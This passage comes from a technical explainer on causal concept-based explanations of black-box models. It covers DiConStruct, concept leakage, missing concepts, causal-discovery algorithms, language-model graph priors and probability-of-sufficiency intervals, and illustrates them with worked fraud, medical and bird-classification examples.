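| Smoking weight | Cholesterol weight | Predicted risk | Risk with smoking at −2 and cholesterol fixed | Direct effect |
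|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.31 | −0.46 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.04 | −0.73 |
| −0.4 | 2.0 | 0.77 | 0.94 | +0.17 |

According to the first two rows, smoking raised this patient's score, but according to the third, it lowered it. With global weights, other patients' scores help to rule out some pairs of weights. If the black-box model gave a non-smoker with the same cholesterol a score of 0.31, only the first pair would fit both patients. With local weights, the explainer can give the non-smoker different weights and still match both scores. The shared training data constrains the weighting functions somewhat, but training only compares concept values with labels and estimated scores with black-box scores, never a weight with the real effect of changing a concept.

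## What happens when a relevant concept is missing?

If the black-box model responds to a concept missing from an explainer's fixed list, the explainer has to either omit that concept's influence or attribute it to the listed concepts. Moreira and colleagues therefore set two conditions that DiConStruct's explanations must meet to be causally valid.

Completeness requires that the concepts with arrows into the score fully explain the black-box model's behaviour, so the list of concepts must be sufficient and the graph must have all the necessary arrows. Exogenous independence requires that the exogenous variables be statistically independent, because a relation between them means that something outside the SCM is affecting several concepts at once.

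A missing concept violates completeness if it affects only the score. It violates independence if it affects two listed concepts and affects the score only through them. It can violate both if it affects two listed concepts and also affects the score directly.

### A stolen account

Suppose that a fraud model responds to three concepts: A for "suspicious device", B for "unusual delivery address" and T for "stolen account". A thief uses his own device and sends the goods to his own address, so T causes both A and B:

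A = T + U_A

B = T + U_B

score = 0.3A + 0.1B + 0.6T

The numbers are invented. Every quantity is measured from its average, and T, U_A and U_B are independent, each with a variance of 1. The model can respond to T directly because the payment record contains other traces of the theft, such as a recent password change.

Now suppose that the experts leave "stolen account" off the list. A surrogate that has only A and B will learn the best-fitting equation

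estimated score = 0.5A + 0.3B

Both weights are 0.2 too high because A and B tend to be high when the account is stolen. The equation still accounts for 89% of the variance in the scores.

Suppose a payment has T = 1, U_A = 1 and U_B = 0, so that A = 2 and B = 1. The model's score and the surrogate's estimate are both 1.3. An analyst asks what the score would have been with an ordinary device, A = 0. A different device would not give the account back to its owner or change the address, so the correct answer is 0.7.

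The surrogate's estimate depends on its graph. Without an arrow between A and B, the address stays the same and the estimate falls to 0.3. With an arrow from A to B, the surrogate also fits B = 0.5A + noise, because the two concepts are correlated. The noise for this payment is 0, so B and the estimate both fall to 0.

| | Change in score with an ordinary device | Change in score with an ordinary address |
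|---|---|---|
| Black-box model | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Surrogate without an arrow between A and B | −1.0 | −0.3 |
| Surrogate with an arrow from A to B | −1.3 | −0.3 |

The surrogate with the arrow from A to B gives the worst answer about the device, yet it can satisfy exogenous independence. The remaining noise in B is uncorrelated with A, and independent of it if all the variables are normally distributed. Without the arrow, the exogenous variables for A and B have a correlation of 0.5, so an engineer would at least see that a cause is missing. Exogenous independence is therefore informative only if the arrows are correct.

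If we knew the true equations, we could analyze counterfactuals even when the exogenous variables were dependent, by holding a payment's exogenous variables fixed. Moreira and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the problem when they write that such dependence would make counterfactual analysis unfeasible. But engineers have to learn the equations from data, and a missing common cause distorts what they learn.

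### Measuring completeness

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a completeness score that compares predictions from the concepts with predictions from the original model:

completeness = (best accuracy from the concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the model − accuracy of guessing)

If guessing achieves 50% accuracy, the concepts allow 80%, and the model achieves 90%, then completeness is (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.75.

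A surrogate's target is the black-box model's own output. The black-box model predicts that output perfectly, so its accuracy, which is the denominator of the completeness score, is 1. Moreira and colleagues conclude that completeness reduces to how accurately the concepts predict the black-box output. The closest measure in their experiments is fidelity, which they calculate as 1 minus the average absolute difference between the two scores.

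This simpler measure doesn't correct for guessing, which matters when the outcome is rare. About 12.6% of the bird photographs show warblers, the group the model has to detect. If the model's average score is close to that, a surrogate that scores every bird 0 has a fidelity of about 87%. The version of DiConStruct with global weights reached 94.3%, only a little over halfway from 87% to 100%.

The version with local weights reached 98.8%, but this is even weaker evidence that the list of concepts is complete. Its weights depend on the black-box score, so it could match that score closely even if the listed concepts were irrelevant.

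In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) recommend a more direct check for CBMs, which is to train several output predictors, from simple to flexible, on the true concept labels. If even the flexible predictors do badly, the concept list is probably incomplete. The same check would work for a surrogate, with black-box scores as the targets.

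### Training for independence

DiConStruct can include a training objective that encourages exogenous independence, based on a method that Hyunjik Kim and Andriy Mnih published in 2018. It has four steps:

1. A neural network computes the exogenous variables for a batch of cases.
2. The training program makes a second batch by shuffling each variable separately. For example, the pairs (0.9, 0.8) and (0.1, 0.2) might become (0.9, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.8). Each variable keeps the same set of values, but the relation between them disappears.
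3. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell real vectors of exogenous variables from shuffled ones.
4. The first network changes its exogenous variables to make the two kinds harder to tell apart.

The quantity that the first network tries to reduce is

L_E = average of ln( f_I(u) / (1 − f_I(u)) ) over the real vectors

where f_I(u) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the vector u is real. If the variables are independent, shuffling makes no difference, and the best estimate is always 0.5. The loss is then ln 1 = 0. If the discriminator gives every real vector a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 2.2. With a good discriminator, L_E approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

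The full training loss is γL_E + βL_C + L_D. L_C measures errors in the concepts, L_D measures errors in the estimated score, and the engineers choose γ and β.

The independence objective made little difference to fidelity. The table gives average test results for the neural-network black boxes, using the best graph for each version.

| | Fidelity without the objective | Fidelity with the objective |
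|---|---|---|
| Birds, global weights | 94.3% | 93.8% |
| Birds, local weights | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Payments, global weights | 96.6% | 96.5% |
| Payments, local weights | 99.3% | 99.2% |

So the objective has almost no downside, but Moreira and colleagues did not test whether it makes the counterfactuals more accurate. Measuring fidelity would not answer this question, because a surrogate can match a prediction exactly and still give wrong counterfactuals, as it does for the payment in the stolen account example.

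Their main metrics also do not measure how independent the exogenous variables became, and the results for the graph with no arrows between concepts give some reason to doubt that they became independent. In that graph each concept value depends only on its own exogenous variable, so independent exogenous variables would make the concept values independent too, even for concepts that usually occur together. This should make related concepts harder to predict. But with global weights, concept accuracy on this graph rose from 75.7% to 75.9% for birds and from 82.4% to 82.5% for payments. Perhaps the concepts were nearly unrelated to begin with, accuracy was too coarse to detect the change, or the training did not achieve independence.

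### How a concept score can carry missing information

An explainer can reach high fidelity with an incomplete list of concepts if their values also encode the missing information. This is concept leakage, the problem Margeloiu and colleagues found in the knee X-rays.

Suppose an explainer gives "suspicious device" a value of 0.95 when the account is stolen and 0.80 when the device is suspicious for some other reason. Both values round to "present", so concept accuracy is unaffected. But their logits are 2.9 and 1.4, so in DiConStruct with global weights, an arrow from this concept would contribute about twice as much in the first case. If an analyst then sets "suspicious device" to "absent", she also removes the information about the theft that was hidden in its value.

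Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatments from biopsies, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the model's concepts. If the model encodes signs of spread in the value for tumour grade, a doctor who corrects the grade may change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

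Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that soft concept values (probabilities or logits) let the output predictor use information about other concepts or about the output. This leakage occurred even when the concept predictor was trained first and on its own. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez argued that hard concepts, which can only be 0 or 1, avoid leakage. Hard concepts should not reduce accuracy either, if the list of concepts is complete and the model represents the dependencies between them.

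Moreira and colleagues expected their SCM to limit leakage somewhat, but left measuring the leakage and testing a version with hard concepts to future work. Their expectation is hard to accept for local weights, because these give information from the input a second route to the score.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Their concepts-task leakage score for a concept is

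CTL = max( 0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y) )

Here c is the concept's true value, ĉ is its predicted value and y is the correct output. I is mutual information, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the output. If the true value removes 30% of that uncertainty and the predicted value removes 45%, CTL is 0.15. A second score, for interconcept leakage, measures how much more information the predicted values of two concepts share than their true values do.

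Ordinary accuracy may not reveal the problem at all. On a dataset of artificial images, Parisini and colleagues compared two CBMs that were both essentially 100% accurate on concepts and on the output. When they replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one CBM did as well as an output predictor trained on true concepts, while the other was 67 percentage points less accurate. Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this kind of accuracy loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

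Missing concepts made leakage worse in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Giving concept accuracy more weight in training generally reduced leakage but did not reliably prevent it when concepts were missing. Hard CBMs had leakage scores close to zero, as expected.

Leakage can be extensive in concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of one probability. On the bird photographs, the models' accuracy stayed essentially the same when researchers removed up to 90% of the concepts, so most of the information behind the predictions must have come from something other than the named concepts.

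*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports similar differences between designs, though from only one training run of each. The leakage score, CTL, was 0.052 for an ordinary CBM, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.002 for an energy-based CBM. The energy-based model scored lowest even though it predicts the output from the image instead of from its concepts, so a low leakage score doesn't show that the concepts explain the output.

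The scores also depend on how researchers estimate mutual information. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of classifier affected the stability of their leakage measure. They tested it mainly on synthetic data. A simpler test, from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), starts with the concepts least correlated with the output. If the predicted values of these concepts identify the output better than the true values do, the predicted values must contain extra information.

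### Extra concepts and residual paths

Engineers can add a missing concept to the list only if someone notices that it is missing and labels it. Otherwise, they can add unnamed variables and let training determine what those variables represent.

Moreira and colleagues suggest adding latent concepts, unnamed variables in the SCM. A latent concept could have arrows into both "suspicious device" and "unusual delivery address", so it could in principle stand for the stolen account. A residual path is simpler and passes information from the input to the output predictor, bypassing the named concepts. It could correct the output weights in the payment example, but not the false arrow from device to address. With either remedy, a reader might learn that 0.6 of the payment's score of 1.3 came from something unnamed.

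Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that leakage is worth accepting. He trained models to identify bird species from only 22 concepts. A CBM designed to prevent leakage was 47.6% accurate, while a hybrid CBM with 500 extra unnamed variables was 73.3% accurate. The two models predicted the named concepts about equally well.

He calls leakage benign if the extra variables contain the information about the output that the named concepts lack, and if the information a named concept provides stays in the part of the model that changes when a user edits that concept. To encourage this, he adds a training loss that penalizes output errors made after every named concept has been set to its true value.

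With this loss, the hybrid CBM used concepts much as the CBM without leakage did. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five variables with the largest weights for each species. Two training runs of the CBM without leakage shared 4.5, while a hybrid CBM trained without the loss shared only 2.0 with the CBM without leakage. The result is encouraging, but similar weights do not show how much of a particular prediction came from the unnamed variables. Parisini and colleagues warn that a model may rely on such variables so heavily that it effectively bypasses its concepts.

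In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove that correcting a concept can make predictions much worse even when a model meets Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions almost exactly. Espinosa Zarlenga, one of the co-authors, had already noted in his earlier paper that the conditions cannot guarantee useful corrections, because the result also depends on the output predictor.

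They also trained hybrid CBMs on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, correcting all 50 concepts slightly improved the predictions on average, but in 91.2% of the orders, predictions were at some point worse than before any correction. Adding a loss that penalises any single correction that increases the error reduced this to 51.4%, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. The harm was usually small, but greater when the concept list was less complete.

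Counterfactual explanations usually change one concept and leave the unnamed variables as they were, so the resulting combination may be unlike anything in the training data. If we set "suspicious device" to absent while an unnamed variable still encodes the thief's device, we may learn little from the model's response about either the concept or the variable.

### Debiasing the concept labels

*Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (Bahadori and Heckerman, 2021) addresses hidden influences that affect both the input and the concept labels. Instead of adding variables, its method replaces each concept label with a prediction of that concept from the output label. If 70% of fraudulent payments and 5% of legitimate ones have suspicious devices, the new training target for "suspicious device" is 0.70 for every fraudulent payment and 0.05 for every legitimate one, which averages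 out influences unrelated to fraud.

The method works only if the hidden influence is unrelated to the output label, so it would not remove the effect of stolen accounts, which are more common among fraudulent payments. The new targets are also poorly suited to explaining a single prediction. Two fraudulent payments get the same target even if only one came from a suspicious device, so the concept value no longer describes the individual payment.

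### MCCE

Gao and Chen (2024), in *MCCE*, designed a surrogate explainer for cases where some concepts are missing. MCCE stands for Missingness-aware Causal Concept Explainer. It takes an encoding H of the input, such as the numbers in a language model's last layer, and removes everything that the listed concepts can predict linearly:

pseudo-concepts = (I − P)H

P projects each column of H onto the listed concepts, and the pseudo-concepts are what remains of each column after subtracting this projection. MCCE then fits a linear equation for the black-box score using both the listed concepts and the pseudo-concepts.

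Gao and Chen tested it on restaurant reviews labelled for food, service, noise and ambiance. People had edited the reviews to change one of these at a time, for example from good food to bad food, so the researchers could compare each estimated effect with the actual change in a language model's predictions. The researchers hid one or two of the four concepts from the explainers. The table gives the average error with two concepts hidden.

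| Language model explained | Listed concepts only | Causal Proxy Model | MCCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.29 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| RoBERTa | 1.30 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The Causal Proxy Model, an earlier method, did about as well as MCCE but has to be trained on pairs of original and edited reviews. MCCE is much easier to use because it needs only ordinary reviews.

Gao and Chen credit the improvement to the information that the pseudo-concepts add, but better information about the score does not automatically correct the effects of the listed concepts. In the payment example, suppose the encoding contains T exactly. The pseudo-concept is then T − (A + B)/3, and the fitted equation is

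score = 0.5A + 0.3B + 0.6 × pseudo-concept

Adding the pseudo-concept reproduces every score exactly, but the weights on A and B are still wrong, because in least squares, adding a variable that is uncorrelated with the others never changes their weights. For our payment, the pseudo-concept is 0. If it stays at 0 when the device becomes ordinary, the estimate is 0.3, the same as without the pseudo-concept. If the explainer recalculates the pseudo-concept with A = 0, it becomes 2/3 and the estimate is 0.7, which is correct.

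Gao and Chen's formula for the edited case appears to include this recalculation. The formula works only if the encoding represents the theft separately from the device, but an encoding of the unedited input will usually contain traces of the original device.

MCCE reports effects for named concepts, but the rest of its equation is hard to interpret because its pseudo-concepts have no names. With nine listed concept values, it worked best with nine or twelve pseudo-concepts. It also has no arrows between concepts, so it can estimate direct effects but not total effects.

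## Where does the causal graph come from, and can it be checked?

Engineers have to give DiConStruct a causal graph before training, because it does not learn one. Moreira and colleagues suggest getting the graph from domain experts or from an algorithm that infers it from data. Other researchers now also ask language models. Even a short list of concepts allows many possible graphs. Three concepts allow 25 causal graphs without cycles, and six, the number in the fraud experiments, allow 3,781,503.

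### Three concepts, several graphs

In an invented example, payment records contain three concepts: A for "suspicious device", B for "unusual delivery address" and C for "suspicious email". We measure each concept in standard deviations from its average. The correlation is 0.6 between A and B, 0.5 between B and C, and 0.3 between A and C. Because 0.3 = 0.6 × 0.5, A and C are unrelated among payments with the same value of B.

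Four graphs connect A and C only through B:

- A → B → C
- A ← B ← C
- A ← B → C
- A → B ← C

The records rule out the last graph. B would be a collider in it, so A and C would be uncorrelated overall but related once we hold B fixed, which is the opposite of what we see. The other three graphs fit the records equally well. Karimi notes that even with unlimited data, causal discovery often recovers only such a group of graphs, called a Markov equivalence class.

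But the graphs in the group give different explanations. Suppose the black-box score is 0.5A + 0.3B + 0.2C, and we manually raise B by 1.

| Graph | Change in A | Change in C | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| A ← B ← C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 |
| A ← B → C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.70 |

If the relations are linear and the noise is normally distributed, we can never tell from more payment records which row is right, as with the two versions of the fraud model. An algorithm that returns a single graph must therefore make a further assumption.

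### How PC works

Moreira and colleagues tried three discovery algorithms, and ruled out any graph in which the score causes a concept. The oldest of the three is PC, a simpler relative of the FCI algorithm that Sani and colleagues used. Like FCI, it connects every pair of variables and then deletes the lines between those that are independent, either on their own or once some of the others are held fixed. It then finds directions in two steps:

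1. Look for two unconnected variables that share a neighbour. If they became independent without holding that neighbour fixed, it is a collider, so draw both arrows into it.
2. Give a direction to any other line for which the opposite direction would create a cycle or a new collider.

In the example, PC deletes the line between A and C because they are independent once B is fixed. This also shows that B is not a collider, so PC stops with two lines that have no arrowheads. DiConStruct needs every line to have a direction, so someone has to choose the remaining directions on other grounds.

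PC assumes that no hidden variable causes two of the listed ones. It also assumes faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph. Faithfulness fails if two effects cancel out. If a suspicious device raised the fraud score by 0.3 directly and lowered it by 0.3 through another concept, the device and the score would look unrelated, and PC would delete the real arrow between them.

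### How ICA-LiNGAM works

ICA-LiNGAM can find the direction of an arrow between just two variables if the relation is linear and the noise does not follow a bell curve. For example, let A be −1 or 1 with equal probability, let the noise N also be −1 or 1, and let B = A + N.

If we predict B from A, the error is N, which is independent of A. If we predict A from B, the best linear prediction is B/2, and the error is 0 when B is 2 or −2 but 1 or −1 when B is 0. The size of the error depends on B, so B cannot be the cause in a model with independent noise. If A and N were normally distributed, the error would be independent of the predictor in both directions, and we could not use it to tell which variable is the cause.

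For more variables, the algorithm uses independent component analysis, a technique for separating mixed signals, to recover the noise terms. It then matches each noise term to its variable, calculates the arrow weights and looks for an order in which every cause comes before its effects. Finally, it removes weights close to zero.

Like PC, it assumes there are no hidden common causes. Its linear equations also fit yes-or-no concepts poorly. The bird labels in Moreira and colleagues' data are all 0 or 1, and a weighted sum plus independent noise will not normally produce only those two values.

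### How NO TEARS works

Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, replaced the search through separate graphs with a gradual adjustment of weights. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a graph of arrows without cycles.) Their method starts with a table W that has a weight for every possible arrow, and minimises

F(W) = (1/2n) ‖X − XW‖² + λ‖W‖₁

X is the data table of n cases. The first term measures how badly each variable's causes predict it. The second adds up the absolute weights, which discourages unnecessary arrows, and λ controls how strongly it does so.

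The weights must also satisfy

h(W) = tr(e^(W∘W)) − d = 0

where d is the number of variables and W∘W is the table of squared weights. The function h adds up the strength of all the round trips along the arrows, so it is zero only if the graph has no cycles. For two variables with weights of 1 in one direction and 0.5 in the other, h is about 0.26. It falls to 0 when either weight does. Because h changes smoothly, a standard optimisation program can reduce the prediction error while pushing h towards zero, and then delete any small weights that remain. Zheng and colleagues guarantee only that the program reaches a point where small adjustments no longer help, which may not be the best graph.

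*Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) gives another reason for doubt. Researchers often test such methods on simulated data, where variance tends to increase from causes to effects because each step adds noise. Methods that minimise squared error can exploit this pattern. A simple baseline matched their performance when the pattern was strong. On standardised data, where every variable has the same variance, the squared-error methods failed to find the true graph or even its equivalence class.

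A two-variable example shows why. Let A have variance 1, and let B = A + noise, where the noise also has variance 1. The table gives the total unexplained variance for each direction, ignoring the penalty on weights.

| Measurement scale | A → B | B → A | Preferred direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.00 | 2.50 | A → B |
| Both variables standardised | 1.50 | 1.50 | neither |
| B in units ten times as large | 1.01 | 0.52 | B → A |

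Changing the units of B reverses the preferred arrow, although the cause is still A.

For two correlated variables, squared error is always lower when the arrow runs from the one with less variance to the one with more. The variance of a yes-or-no concept is p(1 − p), where p is the share of cases in which it is present. In Moreira and colleagues' bird data, 84% of cases have black eyes and 56% have bills shorter than the head, so the variances are 0.14 and 0.25. Squared error would therefore be lower for an arrow from eye colour to bill length only because black eyes are so common. Zheng and colleagues mention that logistic regression can replace squared error for yes-or-no variables, but with only two such variables it fits both directions equally well.

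### Experts

Domain experts can supply directions that the data do not. Moreira and colleagues propose that the experts who chose the concepts should also draw a first graph. Engineers then train DiConStruct with it and accept the graph if the result passes three tests:

- Fidelity is close to 100%.
- The concept predictions are about as accurate as those of a benchmark set beforehand.
- The exogenous variables are independent.

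If fidelity and concept accuracy are both low, the experts redraw the graph or replace its weakest arrows. If only independence fails, they look for a missing concept. Moreira and colleagues did not try this procedure in their experiments, where the graphs came from the three algorithms or had no arrows between concepts.

Experts may also disagree. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, describe a graph of Alzheimer's disease that researchers built from five experts' separate drawings. The drawings differed substantially, and the researchers kept every arrow that at least two experts drew, so the final graph may include arrows that three of the five left out.

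For a model of bus delays in Sweden, experts listed some arrows that must be present and others that must be absent, without attempting a full graph. Such a list cannot replace the complete graph that DiConStruct needs, but it can narrow down the candidates. In the payment example, one statement that an unusual address cannot cause a suspicious device would leave only A → B → C.

### Language models

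Language models are trained on a lot of text about smoking and cholesterol, so they can suggest arrows without being given a dataset. Early tests gave impressive results, but Srivastava and colleagues found that the models had probably memorised the answers. They gave a model such as GPT-4 the name of a standard test graph and a list of its variables, and asked for the arrows. For three small graphs from the 1990s, it reproduced every arrow.

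They then collected four graphs from papers published after the models' training data ended. One was the Alzheimer's graph, with 11 variables and 19 arrows. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of proposed arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows the method finds. A popular method based on a language model scored 0.93 on Asia, one of the old graphs, and 0.54 on the Alzheimer's graph. Using the language model's answer as a starting point for PC raised the Alzheimer's score to 0.67.

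*Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors* (2025) reports a similar sign of memorisation. It compares its method with one that puts the correlations in a prompt and asks for the graph. The gap between the two was smaller on a standard benchmark than on a dataset the researchers had processed themselves, which language models were unlikely to have seen.

Both papers tested models from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may understate what newer models can do. The Alzheimer's scores also measure agreement with a panel of experts who disagreed among themselves. Still, Srivastava and colleagues' general advice to combine language models with data suits this problem, because data can show that two concepts are related and background knowledge can suggest the causal direction. They add that even memorised facts are useful to a scientist whose graph includes well-studied variables.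 Such facts help more with variables like smoking and cholesterol than with one retailer's private definition of "suspicious items".

### A graph without arrows does just as well

Moreira and colleagues trained DiConStruct with the graphs from the three algorithms and, for comparison, with a "trivial" graph in which every concept has an arrow to the score and no concept affects another. The table gives test fidelity without the independence objective.

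| Graph | Birds, local weights | Payments (neural network), local weights | Payments (LightGBM), local weights | Birds, global weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA-LiNGAM | 98.79% | 99.40% | 99.42% | 93.88% |
| NO TEARS | 98.73% | 99.08% | 99.42% | 94.30% |
| PC | 98.37% | 99.27% | 99.40% | 92.84% |
| Trivial | 98.58% | 99.37% | 99.47% | 93.76% |

For birds with local weights, the best and worst graphs differ by 0.42 percentage points. This is less than the standard deviation for any single graph, which was between 0.70 and 0.92 points when Moreira and colleagues repeatedly drew 20 of the trained explainers and kept the best. Concept accuracy was also no higher with the discovered graphs, at 75.3% with the trivial graph and between 74.2% and 75.1% with the others.

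Local weights make high fidelity easy, since they depend on the black-box score itself. But there is a more basic reason why fidelity cannot identify the arrows between concepts, and it applies to global weights as well. Take the patient whose smoking logit was 2 and whose cholesterol equation was

cholesterol = −0.5 + smoking = 1.5

If we delete the arrow from smoking, the network that computes the exogenous variables can make up the difference, because it sees her whole record. The equation becomes

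cholesterol = 1.5

Her cholesterol value and her predicted risk of 0.77 are the same with or without the arrow, so fidelity and concept accuracy don't change. But the explanation does, because if she had not smoked, her predicted risk would have been 0.02 with the arrow and 0.31 without it.

The first two acceptance tests for expert graphs therefore provide almost no evidence about these arrows. The third test, independence, is more useful, because the new exogenous variable for cholesterol contains information about smoking. But it cannot distinguish the three remaining graphs in the payment example, because all of them can have independent noise.

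### What could tell the graphs apart?

Interventions could identify the right graph. In the payment example, one experiment on B would be enough. If only C responds, the graph is A → B → C; if only A responds, it is A ← B ← C; and if both respond, it is A ← B → C. But the experiment has to change the concept in the world. A trial of a programme that helps people stop smoking could test the arrow from smoking to cholesterol, but editing a patient's record could not. Such experiments are not always possible, since a retailer, for example, cannot assign stolen devices to its customers at random.

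Researchers can also test an explainer on data they generate themselves. They write the equations, generate cases, train the explainer and compare its counterfactuals with the correct ones. Srivastava and colleagues generate such data from expert graphs, with each variable equal to a function of its causes plus noise. One version uses linear equations with weights between 0 and 2. Unless researchers rescale such data, variance will usually increase along the arrows, and an algorithm may succeed by exploiting this pattern, as Reisach and colleagues showed. A good result also shows only that the method works on those equations, so the graph for real payments could still be wrong.

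When neither option is available, people have to review the arrows one by one. Workshops with 7 to 12 experts produced one of the new test graphs, on how COVID-19 affects the lungs, and independent experts then validated it. Outside reviewers are particularly valuable for a concept graph, because the people who drew it can easily conclude from high fidelity that they were right.

### Explaining with an incomplete model

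Even a correct graph does not provide the equations. Bjøru and colleagues built a framework that can still give a partial answer when the equations are unknown. It has three components:

- a causal model M of the concepts;
- a mapping α that turns concept values, together with everything else about the input, into an actual input such as a photograph;
- the black-box model h, which makes the prediction.

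The explainer applies them in that order, as in the tests with edited photographs, where an image generator served as α. The framework requires "everything else", such as a photograph's background, to be independent of the concepts. Otherwise, changing a concept should also change the background, and the explainer would not account for that change.

Their main measure is the probability of sufficiency. For a case with prediction y, it is the probability that changing concept C to a new value c′ would have been enough to change the prediction to y′:

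PS = P(prediction would be y′ under do(C = c′) | this case)

To calculate it, the explainer lists every combination of values the affected concepts could take, finds the probability of each from M, and adds up the probabilities of those for which h predicts y′.

Bjøru and colleagues calculated this probability for their age and attractiveness classifiers on the CelebA dataset of celebrity photographs. They built the graphs with software that finds related concepts in the data and uses a language model to set the direction of each arrow, and they added some constraints by hand.

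For one photographed woman, including the relations between concepts raised the probability of a changed label from 0 to 0.121. The classifier had correctly labelled her young, and the test was whether it would have labelled her old if she had been old. In the graph, age affects grey hair and glasses, so the generator made four older versions of her, one for each combination of the two. The classifier labelled her young in the version with neither grey hair nor glasses, and old in the other three. The probability of sufficiency is therefore the probability that she would have had grey hair, glasses or both if she had been old.

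The equation for grey hair divides people into groups that follow different rules.

| Who has grey hair under the rule | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 77.4% |
| Older men | 15.1% |
| Older men and older women | 7.1% |
| All men and older women | 0.3% |
| Everybody | 0.1% |

The woman is young and does not have grey hair, which rules out only the last group. If she had been old, the third and fourth rules would have given her grey hair, with a probability of about 7%. Glasses bring the total to 12.1%. Without the arrows between concepts, only her age would change, and the classifier would still label her young.

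Across many photographs, giving people grey hair was enough to change the label from young to old with a probability of 0.318 (0.580 for men and 0.181 for women). For adding glasses, the probability was only 0.002. Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge that the grey-haired images were of poorer quality, which may have influenced the classifier.

Bjøru and colleagues' results sometimes differed sharply from those of TCAV. Arched eyebrows had a probability of sufficiency of 0.034 for young women labelled unattractive, but a TCAV score of 0.995 for women labelled unattractive. They suggest that TCAV may have picked up concepts that tend to occur with arched eyebrows. The two numbers also measure different things, since a change can raise the attractiveness score in nearly every photograph without raising it enough to change the label.

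### Intervals instead of single numbers

The shares in the grey hair table come from both data and judgments about which rules are plausible. Grey hair depends on two yes-or-no concepts, gender and age, so there are 16 possible rules. Bjøru and colleagues excluded implausible ones, such as a rule under which people have grey hair only while they are young, until only one set of shares fitted the data.

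A smaller example shows what happens without such choices. Suppose a suspicious device can cause an unusual address, and the black-box model blocks a payment exactly when the address is unusual. In the records, 10% of payments from ordinary devices and 40% from suspicious devices have unusual addresses. Four rules are possible for how the address depends on the device, and the data fit many different mixtures of them. The table shows the two extremes.

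| When the address is unusual | First extreme | Second extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 60% | 50% |
| Always | 10% | 0% |
| Only if the device is suspicious | 30% | 40% |
| Only if the device is ordinary | 0% | 10% |

The model approved a payment with an ordinary device and an ordinary address. Would it have blocked the payment if the device had been suspicious? The payment must follow the first or third rule, which together cover 90% of payments. The model would have blocked it only under the third, so the probability of sufficiency is 30/90 = 0.33 at one extreme and 40/90 = 0.44 at the other. Without further knowledge, we can only say that the probability lies between these values. If an expert can rule out the last rule, because a suspicious device never makes an address more ordinary, only the first extreme remains and the probability is 0.33.

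Bjøru and colleagues calculated such intervals by allowing every possible rule. For the woman in the photograph, the interval was 0.121 to 0.138. For making people old across the whole group labelled young, it was 0.970 to 0.973, so the choice of equations hardly mattered. For adding makeup to young women labelled unattractive, it was 0.401 to 0.442. The estimate that ignored makeup's effects on other concepts was 0.353, which is too low for any set of equations that fits the data and the graph.

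Intervals are not always this narrow. Suppose the model blocked another payment, which had an ordinary device but an unusual address, and we ask whether it would have approved the payment if the device had been suspicious. This payment must follow the second or fourth rule. At the first extreme it follows the second, so the answer is certainly no, and at the second extreme it follows the fourth, so the answer is certainly yes. The interval therefore runs from 0 to 1, even though the graph and the data are the same as before. Bjøru and colleagues warn that this can happen when the observed case is unlikely, which is often when an explanation is most needed, and that two models may then give opposite explanations with complete certainty.

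These intervals allow for unknown equations but assume that the graph is correct. If several graphs remain possible, an explainer can repeat the calculation for each and report the full range. In the example with three concepts, raising B by 1 would increase the score by between 0.40 and 0.70, so an analyst would know that the effect of the unusual address was at least 0.40.

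## Does a causal concept explanation cost accuracy or time?

Engineers can build a causal concept explanation into the model that makes the predictions, or they can train a separate surrogate to explain that model. A built-in explanation is part of the calculation that produces the prediction, but restricting the model to a short list of concepts may make it less accurate. A surrogate leaves the black-box model's predictions unchanged but may explain them incorrectly.

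### What the bottleneck cost

Moreira and colleagues compared the two approaches on identifying warblers in bird photographs and detecting fraud in about 5.5 million payments to an online retailer, 2% of which were fraudulent. For the payments, the explainers and CBMs used a sample of 584,000 for which the fraud system's predictions were least certain, since analysts would most often need explanations for those. To compare predictions, the researchers let each model wrongly flag 5% of the other birds or legitimate payments and measured the share of warblers or frauds it caught.

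| Model that makes the predictions | Warblers caught | Frauds caught |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box neural network | 79.05% | 63.35% |
| The same network with DiConStruct beside it | 79.05% | 63.35% |
| Joint CBM | 67.33% | 47.47% |

Out of 1,000 frauds, the joint CBM, which learns the concepts and the outcome together, would catch about 159 fewer than the neural network.

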